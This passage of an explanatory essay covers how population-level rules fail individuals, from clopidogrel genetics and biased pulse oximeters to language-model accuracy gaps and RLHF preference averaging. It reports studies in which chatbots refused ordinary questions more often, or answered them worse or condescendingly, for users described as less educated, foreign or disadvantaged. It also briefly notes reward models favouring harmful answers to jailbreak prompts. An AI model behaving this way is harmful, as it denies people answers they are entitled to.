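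*CYP2C19 variability and clinical outcomes of clopidogrel, proton pump inhibitors, and voriconazole* (Hardi, Barinda and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 141,614 people in which 15 percent of East Asians and 3 percent of Europeans were poor metabolizers. In one study of Papuan Indonesians, 57 percent were. Many more people carry at least one nonworking copy of the CYP2C19 gene. The two common nonworking versions make up about 36 percent of gene copies among Chinese Singaporeans, so if copies pair at random, about 13 percent of people have two nonworking copies and about 60 percent have at least one. *Advancing stroke genetics in Hawai‘i and the Pacific Islands* (Brown, Galang and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 30 percent of Native Hawaiians carry nonworking versions.

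Among clopidogrel users in Southeast Asia, Hardi and colleagues found that the odds of a heart attack or other major cardiovascular event within a year were about 2.5 times as high for poor and intermediate metabolizers as for everyone else. In one of the studies, 1.2 percent of normal metabolizers had such an event, compared with 7.1 percent of intermediate and 11.4 percent of poor metabolizers. These studies are small, and all the patients took the drug, so the results alone can't show whether the drug worked less well in these patients or they were already at higher risk. A randomized comparison can distinguish these explanations, and Brown and colleagues describe a stroke trial in which adding clopidogrel to aspirin helped patients overall but didn't benefit carriers of a nonworking copy.

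Under two sets of prescribing guidelines, doctors should avoid clopidogrel in poor metabolizers. These patients are exceptions in the full sense because they have other drugs available. A genetic test identifies them much more reliably than ancestry does, since most East Asians are not poor metabolizers and some Europeans are.

Hawaii sued Bristol-Myers Squibb and Sanofi, the makers of clopidogrel, for failing to warn patients and doctors. According to the Circuit Court of the First Circuit, State of Hawai‘i's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (2024), an internal analysis from before the drug's 1998 launch had found that 32 percent of patients had less than a 20 percent response to it in laboratory tests. The companies' main trial had found clopidogrel slightly better than aspirin overall. But only 5 percent of participants were not white, and the internal report noted a statistically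 significant difference by race, with more cardiovascular events on clopidogrel among Black and Asian patients. The published article left this out. In 2000, when a medical director proposed a small study comparing Black and white patients, colleagues at Sanofi warned that it might "show a difference".

The companies argued that they had believed a different enzyme did most of the conversion. The judge rejected this argument and ordered them to pay $916 million. They settled for $700 million in 2025 while an appeal was pending (Insurance Journal, 2025). The case concerned what the companies failed to disclose. It did not determine how many people had heart attacks that another drug would have prevented, and Hawaii's Supreme Court had overturned an earlier finding of substantial injury to consumers.

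*Long-Term Antithrombotic Therapy After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* (Abdelgader, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large trials, mostly in Korea, in which clopidogrel did better than aspirin, although one might expect it to do badly in East Asia. Both trials gave one of the two drugs to patients who had received a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. In HOST-EXAM, which had 5,438 patients, 5.7 percent of those on clopidogrel died or had a heart attack, stroke, readmission for heart trouble or serious bleeding within two years, compared with 7.7 percent of those on aspirin. The advantage persisted after ten years, although the death rates did not differ significantly. In SMART-CHOICE 3, which followed 5,506 high-risk patients, those on clopidogrel had about 29 percent fewer deaths, heart attacks and strokes.

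These results are compatible with the genetics. Clopidogrel can beat aspirin on average if it helps normal metabolizers enough to outweigh what poor metabolizers lose. HOST-EXAM enrolled only patients who had taken two anti-clotting drugs for at least six months without a serious event. Clopidogrel is commonly one of the two, so this requirement may have excluded some of the people for whom it doesn't work. Clopidogrel may well be the better default for Korean patients at this stage of treatment, but a poor metabolizer among them may still need a different drug.

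### Patterns between people and within one person

A system that learns from comparisons between people can also give one person the wrong advice about what to change. Faster typists, for example, tend to make fewer mistakes than slower ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when they speed up. Someone who followed the population pattern to reduce their errors would type faster and make more of them.

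A process is ergodic if, roughly, the patterns found between people also hold within each person over time. Typing speed and accuracy are not ergodic. Even if speeding up reduced every typist's accuracy by the same amount, the population pattern would still mislead them all.

Testing for ergodicity requires repeated measurements of the same people. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* (Lundh, 2023) describes a study by Fisher and colleagues that compared variation within and between individuals in six samples. The variance was up to four times as large within individuals as between them, and the average correlations also differed. Between individuals, more fear always went with more avoidance. Within individuals, some showed no such relationship, and a few were more likely to approach a situation when they felt afraid. A therapist who assumed that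 every patient avoids what they fear would be wrong about these few.

Personality research has found something similar. Psychologists usually describe differences between people with five broad traits, known as the Big Five. Lundh cites work by Molenaar and Campbell, who analyzed individual people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire over many occasions. Two to four factors were enough to describe how each person varied from one occasion to the next, and their number and makeup differed from person to person.

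Such findings are a reason to doubt advice drawn from surveys taken at one point in time, but a weaker reason to doubt randomized trials. A trial of typing speed would assign people their speeds instead of letting them choose, so it would show that speeding up causes errors. The trial's average can still be wrong for a particular person, but only if the effect varies from person to person.

### Predicting who will benefit

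Doctors can sometimes predict which patients will benefit more from a treatment without knowing how they differ biologically. Suppose a drug cuts everyone's risk of a heart attack by a quarter and causes serious bleeding in 2 percent of the people who take it. For a patient with a 40 percent risk of a heart attack, the drug lowers that risk to 30 percent, which is probably worth the danger of bleeding. A patient with a 4 percent risk would do better to avoid the drug, because it would lower the risk only to 3 percent. The second patient is therefore an exception to a policy of prescribing the drug by default, even though it reduces both patients' risk by the same proportion.

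The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) statement builds on this idea in its recommendations for analyzing trials (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020). It describes two approaches. Risk modeling predicts each patient's risk of the bad outcome from several features at once, then compares the drug with the control treatment among patients at similar risk. Effect modeling lets the drug's effect depend on individual features, as it does with *CYP2C19*.

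Effect modeling is more likely to go wrong. Trials record patients' outcomes but not the treatment's effect on each patient, so when a model has many features and few patients, chance differences between the two groups can easily look like differences in benefit. The PATH statement therefore urges more caution with effect models, particularly when there is little earlier evidence that the chosen features matter.

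Even predicting outcomes, which is easier than predicting effects, has proved difficult in psychiatry. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud and colleagues (2024) trained machine learning models to predict how patients with schizophrenia would fare on antipsychotics. The models were accurate within the trial used to develop them but did no better than chance on patients in other trials of the same kind of drug. Training the models on several trials together didn't help them predict outcomes in the one left out.

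Munkholm and colleagues note that decades of research have not identified any clinical feature or biological marker that doctors use to choose an antidepressant. That might be because the drugs' effects hardly vary between patients, or because they depend on things nobody has measured. Clopidogrel was an easier case because researchers knew which enzyme to examine, and a laboratory test could show whether the drug was working before the patient had another heart attack.

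## Accuracy gaps between subgroups

A model or a measuring device describes some people more accurately than others. A subgroup performance gap is a difference in a model's accuracy or error rates between groups of people, such as native and non-native speakers of English.

Performance gaps and differences in treatment effect can occur separately. A model might predict heart attacks equally well for clopidogrel users with working and nonworking copies of *CYP2C19*, although the two groups need different drugs. Another model might predict the severity of flu less accurately for people over 80 than for people in their sixties, although both groups should get the vaccine. A performance gap turns people into exceptions only when the errors lead to the wrong action. (Groups can also differ in how often a model's stated margin of error contains the truth, and an accurate answer can be safe for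 one user and dangerous for another.)

Suppose a model is right 96 percent of the time for a group that makes up 95 percent of its users, and 70 percent of the time for everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 96 + 0.05 × 70 = 94.7 percent. It is wrong on about one prediction in 19 overall, but on nearly one in three for the smaller group, which makes up 5 percent of users and receives 28 percent of the errors. Closing the gap by improving the smaller group's accuracy would raise overall accuracy by only 1.3 points. The developer could get the same increase by raising the larger group's accuracy from 96 to 97.4 percent, which might well be easier.

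### Oxygen readings that are too high

A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and uses light to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Its formula for turning light into an oxygen level comes from measurements on volunteers, so it too is a rule learned from other people. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, and the estimate tends to be too high on darker skin.

Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare* cites a 2020 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared oximeter readings with the oxygen level in blood drawn from an artery. In the study's main group of patients, when the oximeter read 92 to 96 percent, the true level was below 88 percent in about 12 percent of measurements from Black patients and 4 percent of those from white patients.

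An oximeter reading that is three points too high does no harm to a patient whose true oxygen saturation is 97 percent. But if a hospital gives extra oxygen only below 92 percent, a patient at 90 percent whose oximeter reads 93 will not get it. This patient is a hidden exception, because the display would look the same for a patient correctly measured at 93.

The error can also affect other diagnoses. Sleep studies often use an oximeter to judge the severity of sleep apnea. According to *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), investigators at the Mass General Brigham hospital system found that scoring based on oxygen readings picked up roughly 20 percent fewer breathing events in Black participants than in white ones. The events were defined by airflow, which does not depend on skin color. Some Black patients may therefore get a milder diagnosis than they should.

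The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned about the problem in 2021. Its page *Pulse Oximeters* lists skin pigmentation among the things that can distort a reading, along with poor circulation, cold skin and nail polish. In January 2025, after two expert panels, the FDA published draft guidance for manufacturers. RAPS, an organization for regulatory professionals, reports that in the draft the agency asks for more study participants, a standard scale of skin tones, and data from both laboratories and ordinary care. The FDA also proposed an online list of oximeters that have passed the new review, according to Undark (2025).

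The draft is not yet in effect, and its recommendations would not be binding even in final form. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FDA put the final version on its second tier of priorities for the coming fiscal year. Until the final version appears, the 2013 guidance applies. Neither document helps people who buy oximeters sold as wellness or sports products, because the FDA doesn't review those.

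### A risk score with the wrong target

The oximeter measures blood oxygen less accurately in patients with darker skin. A health-risk score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care had a different flaw. It predicted health-care costs quite well, but the hospitals were using it to judge medical need.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients with their medical records. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the program, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8.

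The score's developers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But Black patients had less access to care, so hospitals and insurers spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. As a result, the score underestimated their needs relative to those of white patients. Correcting this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

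An ordinary audit of the score's accuracy against costs would have missed this gap, because the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. More data on Black patients wouldn't have helped either, because it would only have improved the model's predictions of how little hospitals spent on them. Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap by comparing the score with illness, which the model wasn't trained to predict.

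The study covers one algorithm at one academic medical center, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, so its figures may not hold elsewhere. Even a score that predicted illness perfectly could select the wrong patients. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the program's key assumption is that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit the most. Accurate predictions of illness can't establish this, because it is a claim about the effects of treatment.

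### How people write to a chatbot

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested how much a user's command of English affects the answers they get. They had a language model translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, varying the content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation) separately. Then 34 open-weight models answered a sample of 5,000 of the requests, all for writing tasks such as summarizing an argument or editing a text.

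Another model graded the answers on a five-point scale. Improving one of these features by one point on a four-point scale raised the grade by 0.04 to 0.14 points. For comparison, making the answering model ten times larger raised it by about 0.21. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but a badly organized request with a limited vocabulary tended to get an answer with the same weaknesses.

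Content had one of the largest effects, but a request that scores low on content is vague and undeveloped, and a human assistant would do worse with it too. The effect of spelling and punctuation is better evidence that models serve some people badly for no good reason. Grammar seems to matter less. Among requests with similar meanings, better grammar went with slightly worse answers, if anything. The AI grades correlated only moderately with human ones (0.55), and the test stopped after one answer. A real user could ask again and perhaps get an equally good text with extra work.

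Tests have also found gaps between dialects. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) describes one benchmark on which models did consistently worse with Indian English than with American English, and another on which they did worse with five less common English dialects across 12 datasets.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports on multiple-choice questions reworded in several dialects. Of the questions that models answered correctly in standard English, they got 5 to 16 percent wrong on one benchmark and 7 to 20 percent wrong on another when the wording changed to Singaporean or African American English. These figures exaggerate the gap because they leave out any questions that models got wrong in standard English but right in the dialect. Average accuracy across all the questions also fell, but by less.

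### What a chatbot knows about the user

A user's dialect suggests who they are even when they don't state their identity. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared the effects of dialect and stated identity by asking two small open-weight models to complete sentences from Wikipedia. When the user introduced himself as a Black man, the models refused more often and their answers were less similar to the original text. When the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English, the models refused less often than with standard English and stayed slightly closer to the original, but they wrote more negatively about subjects such as politics and religion.

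Only the instruction was in dialect in this test. The sentence to complete was still in standard English, so the task was no harder to understand, and the result doesn't necessarily contradict the other dialect tests.

A chatbot with a memory may apply what it has learned about a user to questions where that information is irrelevant. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a 33-question test of emotional understanding, which included questions such as what a man is most likely to feel after an unexpected promotion. Reviewers had removed questions whose right answer might depend on who was asking. The models took the test with no information about the user, then with profiles of users who were either wealthy and well connected or facing financial and social barriers. The table shows the share of correct answers for five of the models.

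| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

Fang and colleagues focused mostly on the accuracy gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users, but for Claude and Llama this gap was small compared with the accuracy lost by adding any profile at all. Qwen2.5 did better with disadvantaged users than with advantaged ones, and GPT-OSS was more accurate with either profile than with none.

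Disability is harder to test in this way because it often changes the right answer. In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) asked 21 models questions with and without a mention of a disability. The quality score fell by at least 5 percent in 23 to 57 percent of the pairs, depending on the model. But the paired questions are not equivalent. One asks how parents can support their children's education at home, and its partner asks the same about children with vision impairments, which takes more specialized knowledge to answer. The figures also leave out the pairs in which the score rose. The mistakes themselves are more convincing evidence. Llama 3.1 8B recommended wheelchair accommodations to people with visual impairments and Braille to people with hearing impairments.

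Much of this work builds on *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), which put a short biography of the user before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. In one comparison, Claude 3 Opus answered 95.6 percent of the science questions correctly with no biography, 94.8 percent for a highly educated Iranian, 91.7 percent for an American with little education, and 69.3 percent for an Iranian with little education. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in the same comparison.

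Claude also refused to answer 10.9 percent of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6 percent when it was given no biography. When one such user asked on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude replied that the question was unrelated to fishing, folk music and life in his Russian village.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures. People also rarely describe their village before asking a science question. The models tested are old, and even the more recent studies used open-weight models or commercial ones from 2024 and 2025, so the gaps may be smaller, or different, in the strongest chatbots of late 2026.

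The result still matters for deciding when to treat a user as an exception. Claude could answer the questions, since it answered them correctly for other people. The day of ovulation doesn't depend on who is asking, so the villager needed the default answer, but the model treated him as an exception.

### Why group audits don't reach individuals

A developer could close every accuracy gap reported in these studies and still serve some people badly. One difficulty is that each added trait multiplies the number of groups and leaves fewer people in each, as with treatment effects. Fang and colleagues got 81 profiles from four traits with three values each. If 10,000 test users were spread evenly over those profiles, each profile would have about 123 people, and a measured accuracy of 90 percent would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

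Real data are often spread unevenly across subgroups. The sleep apnea dataset in *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) has 1,152 patients, but only 48 are women under 30. A test set with a fifth of the patients would include about ten of these women, so one wrong prediction would change the group's measured accuracy by about ten percentage points.

Members of a group also differ from one another. An oximeter's error depends on skin tone, circulation and other physical factors, so a study that compares Black and white patients can't establish how far off the reading is for a particular Black patient. Likewise, an accuracy of 70 percent could mean that a model has a 70 percent chance of being right about each member of the group, or that it is always right about seven members in ten and always wrong about the other three. With one prediction per person,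 the audit would give the same result in both cases.

Equal accuracy is not necessarily an improvement. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that some methods close gaps by making predictions worse for the group that the model served well.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is the main technical response to the problem of too many groups. A risk score is calibrated if, among the people with a score of 30 percent, about 30 percent go on to have the outcome. A calibrated score can still have large errors. If half the people with that score are women whose true risk is 20 percent and the other half are men whose true risk is 40 percent, the score is calibrated overall but too high for the women and too low for the men.

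*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) therefore requires a score to be calibrated within each of a large collection of groups, which can overlap. The collection might include women, people over 60, and women over 60. Roughly, a score *f* is multicalibrated if

|E[*Y* | *f*(*X*) = *v*, *X* ∈ *S*] − *v*| ≤ α

for every group *S* in the collection and every score *v*. Here *Y* is 1 if the person has the outcome and 0 otherwise, and α is the largest error the developer will accept.

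One way to achieve this is to start with any score and search for a group in which it is off by more than α. If 50 percent of the young women with a score of 30 percent fall ill, the procedure raises their score to 50 percent and searches again. Each correction reduces the average squared error by enough that the search must eventually stop.

The paper proves that for any collection of large groups, some multicalibrated score is only slightly more complicated than the description of the groups. The collection can contain every large group that a certain kind of simple calculation picks out, so nobody has to list the groups by hand. For rich collections, though, finding the groups that need correction can take an impractical amount of computing.

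Multicalibration gives much better protection than an audit of two or three categories, but its guarantee doesn't extend to individuals. It covers only groups that are large and that the system can recognize from what it observes, so it would not protect the user who asks about fasting without mentioning an eating disorder. Within each group, the guarantee holds only on average, much as a CATE is an average effect.

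The benefit of recalibrating by subgroup also depends on the outcome being predicted. The health-risk score was already well calibrated for costs among both Black and white patients, so recalibrating its cost predictions by race would have changed very little.

### When group attributes make predictions worse

Suriyakumar and colleagues show that adding age, sex or race to a model's inputs can make predictions worse for some of the groups concerned. Developers often add these inputs as a simpler way to improve predictions for a group, assuming that more information can only help. The researchers trained two models to screen for sleep apnea, one with age and sex as inputs and one without.

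| Group | Patients | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Adding age and sex as inputs lowered the overall error by a point but raised it by almost three points for young men and older women. These errors were measured on the training data, where extra inputs have an advantage. In the paper's main experiments, which tested the models on new patients, adding age and sex in the same way raised the overall error by a point.

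The usual method of adding such attributes explains part of the problem. It gives each attribute a fixed weight, so the model adds one amount to the risk for being young and another for being female, whatever the combination. Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate this with an invented disease that affects young men and older women but not young women or older men. A model without age and sex predicts that nobody is ill and makes 50 errors in 101 cases. The best such model with age and sex adds to the risk for being young and for being female. It classifies young men, older women and older men correctly, but gives the highest risk to young women, who are all healthy. It makes 24 errors, all on young women whom the simpler model had classified correctly.

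In four of six clinical datasets, the usual method made predictions significantly less accurate for at least one group. Training a separate model for each group avoids the fixed weights but leaves less data for each model. For sleep apnea, separate models cut the overall error on new patients by seven points but raised it by almost eight points for one group.

Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two checks for each group. Its members should get better predictions than they would from a model that doesn't use group attributes, and better predictions than they would by claiming to belong to another group. A model that predicted deaths among patients with kidney injury failed the second check because men whose recorded race was neither Black nor white would have had an error rate 5.6 points lower if they had reported a different race.

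When a model that uses group attributes does worse for a group than a model that leaves them out, the developer can give that group the second model's predictions. Many groups were too small to tell whether using the attributes helped or harmed them. In those cases, Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that developers may prefer not to ask for sensitive information, such as whether a patient has HIV, unless it demonstrably improves the predictions.

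## What is lost when people's preferences are averaged in training

A model that misjudges a patient's risk of sleep apnea has missed the correct answer. But two people can ask a chatbot the same question, want different answers, and both be right about what suits them. Developers still usually train a chatbot to raise a single score fitted to many people's choices.

### From comparisons to a reward

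The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from the original model.

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a person prefers A is

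P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being picked, and a wider gap brings the chances closer to 0 and 100 percent. The formula treats disagreement as noise, as if everyone shared the same scale and sometimes picked the wrong answer by accident.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80 percent of users prefer answer A, which leaves the grant out, and 20 percent prefer answer B, which explains it. The training data don't record anyone's income, so the reward model can learn only that users prefer A 80 percent of the time. Training fits *p*, the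 predicted chance that a user prefers A, by minimizing −0.8 ln *p* − 0.2 ln(1 − *p*). The minimum is at *p* = 0.8, so A's score is higher than B's by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

That gap describes neither group, since the richer students nearly always choose A and the poorer ones nearly always choose B. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons predicts a weighted average of the groups' preferences. Each group's weight is its share of the feedback, so people who use the chatbot but never rate its answers have no weight.

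The next stage of training can turn this majority into near unanimity. A language model that only maximizes reward will give everyone A, because any positive gap is enough. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy is

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × e^((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/β),

where π is how often the trained model gives each answer and π₀ is how often the starting model did. If the starting model gave A and B equally often and β is 0.5, the ratio is 4² = 16, so the trained model gives A 16 times out of 17, or 94 percent of the time. A penalty of weight 1 would keep the original 80 percent, and a penalty of 0.25 would raise it to 99.6 percent.

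According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many prominent projects remove the minority even earlier, by replacing the votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. The 80 percent then becomes 100 percent, and the low-income students' votes disappear from the data.

### What comparisons leave out

Suppose a richer student who gets B loses one unit, because they have to skip a paragraph they don't need. A low-income student who gets A loses ten, because they may never find out how to afford college. If 80 students are richer and 20 are low-income, they lose 20 × 10 = 200 units when everyone gets A and 80 × 1 = 80 when everyone gets B. The training favors A, although A does more harm.

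If the losses were reversed, A would be a much better answer, but the students would make the same choices. More comparisons would only make the 80 percent estimate more precise, just as a larger drug trial doesn't narrow the range of patients who may have been harmed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this for hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a student's income or the instructions a rater was following. For any fixed procedure that turns comparisons into scores, there is some population for which the scores rank answers differently than average benefit would, even with unlimited data. They also prove that standard fitting ranks answers correctly if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to each answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet that condition because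 income matters much more for one answer than for the other.

They also prove that when people disagree, standard fitting ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average chance that a person prefers the answer to another picked at random. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to score each answer independently.

The Borda count favors the majority's choice when there are two answers, but it may not when there are three. Suppose 60 people out of 100 rank A first, B second and C third, while the other 40 rank B first, C second and A third. A wins 60 percent of the time against either rival. B wins only 40 percent of the time against A but always beats C, so its average is 70 percent and it gets the highest reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts this among the known failures of the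 Borda count, since A would win any head-to-head vote. But B is arguably the better choice, because it is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of 40 people. A more serious problem is that the result depends on which answers the developers happened to include, since A would win if C were left out.

Richer data would help. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish a population that doesn't care from one divided equally between strong opposing views. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out how preferences are distributed. The time people take to choose may also indicate how much they care.

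### What the impossibility theorem proves

Chakraborty and colleagues call their main theorem an impossibility result for training with a single reward. For each group, they compare a policy trained on everyone's pooled reward with one trained on the group's own reward. The alignment gap is how much worse the pooled policy does by the group's own standard, including the penalty. They state that

alignment gap ≥ (λ / (64β²*L*)) × ε(1 − η) / *D*².

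Here η is the group's share of the feedback, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and β is the weight of the penalty. The constants λ, *L* and *D* depend on the policy and on the features the reward model uses. The guaranteed gap is larger for small groups with unusual preferences. In the Pell Grant example, 1 − η is 0.8 for low-income students and 0.2 for the others.

The theorem assumes that each group follows the Bradley–Terry formula, that rewards are weighted sums of bounded features, and that the data are unlimited. It also requires ε to be positive, which means that the group must differ from some second group by more than any other group does. The proof sketch squares the difference between the rewards, which suggests that ε(1 − η) should be squared too. The exact formula may therefore be wrong, but the gap would be positive either way.

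"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result. If two groups want opposite answers and the system can't tell them apart, any policy shared by both, including the one the paper recommends, will serve at least one group less well than a policy of its own would. The theorem doesn't show that another way of training one model for everyone would do better.

In the paper's experiments, GPT-4 played users from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, the reward model correctly predicted 67 percent of one group's choices and 70 percent of the other's. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72 percent for the majority and 42 percent for the minority, which is worse than guessing. Overall accuracy, weighted by group size, was about 69 percent in both cases, so it does not show the drop in accuracy for the minority.

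### Putting the worst-off group first

MaxMin-RLHF, the remedy in the same paper, trains the language model to maximize the reward of whichever group has the lowest reward. It doesn't require anyone's age or income, but it does require a record of which comparisons came from the same person and a set number of groups to look for. It fits one reward model per group, assigns each person to the group whose model best predicts their choices, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

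In one test, GPT-4 judged answers to 50 prompts by each group's standards. When the majority was ten times larger than the minority, a model trained on the pooled reward beat the starting model 55 percent of the time by the majority's standards and 45 percent by the minority's. The MaxMin model beat it 57.5 and 60 percent of the time. However, the MaxMin model seems to have learned from groups of equal size. With equal groups, the pooled method scored 56 and 52 percent, so balancing the data may explain much of the minority's gain.

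In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) compared several ways of combining rewards from different countries. They trained a small model to rank possible answers to survey questions, and each country scored the rankings using its own population's opinions. In one test, the worst-served country scored 0.47 when training used the average reward and 0.44 when it used the lowest reward on each question. The worst-served country scored 0.45 under a method that gave more weight to countries the model had served badly in the past, although that method had the best average. These differences are small, and the survey data may contain less conflict than other settings would. Still, a rule designed to protect the worst-off group doesn't always do so.

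### Keeping the parties separate

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers. Half the population values A at 1, B at ½ and C at 0, and the other half swaps the values of A and C. In the pooled data, every comparison is a tie, so a single reward model can't identify B as the compromise. A developer who knows which group each comparison came from can fit a separate reward for each group and decide openly how to combine them.

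With separate rewards, an egalitarian rule, which maximizes the worse-off party's reward, selects B because both parties get ½. The Nash rule, which multiplies the parties' rewards, also selects B. A utilitarian rule, which adds the rewards, ranks all answers equally because each totals 1. The data can't show which rule is right, but with separate rewards someone at least has to choose one.

The paper derives limits on how far the resulting policy can fall short when data are scarce. These guarantees assume that each party's label is known and fixed, and that people don't misreport their preferences to influence the result. To learn these labels, a college advice chatbot might have to ask students for their family income, which many would prefer not to give.

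### Rewards that match the shares of opinion

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs neither group labels nor a record of who made which choice. It replaces the single reward model with a small weighted set of reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that score one answer higher matches the share of people who prefer it. In the Pell Grant example, one reward model that scores A higher, with weight 0.8, and one that scores B higher, with weight 0.2, would be enough. To learn these shares, developers need several people to vote on the same pair of answers.

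Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models can take an impractical amount of computing, but the paper proves that small sets can come close. On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models matched people's votes better than any single model that always predicts the majority's choice. This comparison is weak in one respect, because a single Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of ln 4 also predicts an 80 percent majority exactly. But with a set, developers can use each reward model to train a chatbot with its own consistent outlook.

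Users could then see several answers, choose the chatbot that suits them, or get one at random in proportion to the weights. Random selection preserves variety across the population, but a low-income student would still get A 80 percent of the time. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes a worse case. One group chooses an answer 80 percent of the time, and another group of equal size chooses it 20 percent of the time. A model gives that answer to the first group 20 percent of the time and to the second 80 percent of the time. The model exactly matches the overall population rate of 50 percent while reversing the preferences of both groups.

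### The remedies applied to the same students

The table applies these approaches to 100 students, using the costs of one and ten units from before.

| Policy | How often it gives A | Cost to the 80 | Cost to the 20 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, no penalty | 100% | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Pooled reward, penalty of 0.5 | 94% | 5 | 188 | 193 |
| Random choice from a calibrated set | 80% | 16 | 160 | 176 |
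| Worst-off group first | 9% | 73 | 18 | 91 |
| Lowest total cost | 0% | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Each student gets the answer they prefer | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Putting the worst-off group first works well here only because the calculation uses the true costs. Rewards learned from comparisons mostly reflect how consistently people choose, which may have little to do with how much the outcome matters to them. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that existing methods for handling diverse preferences generally assume that everyone's preferences are equally strong. Under that assumption, the worst-off rule would give A half the time, at a total cost of 140, and the rule meant to minimize total cost would give everyone A. The worst-off rule would also split the answers evenly if the minority were one student in a hundred with little to lose.

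The calibrated set and the policy in the last row both give A 80 percent of the time, but the last policy gives it to the right students, which requires learning what each user wants. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes methods that treat each person's reward as a mixture of a few shared components and estimate the mixture from a handful of choices. The evidence for chatbots is still limited. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) notes that one well-known method, Variational Preference Learning, was used to adapt policies only in simulated control tasks, and that its language experiments tested only the reward model. Such methods also have nothing to learn from when a student asks a first question, because the student hasn't made any choices yet.

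A system that knows nothing about the user can also be cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range indicating hidden context. In their data, some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25 percent of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Ranking answers by the low end of their range reduced this to 13 percent but also lowered accuracy on ordinary requests from 68 to 66 percent. A similar rule might avoid answers that are very bad for a few people. But the model would still learn from comparisons, so it couldn't reliably distinguish a harm from one ten times as large.

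### Preferences that should not be served

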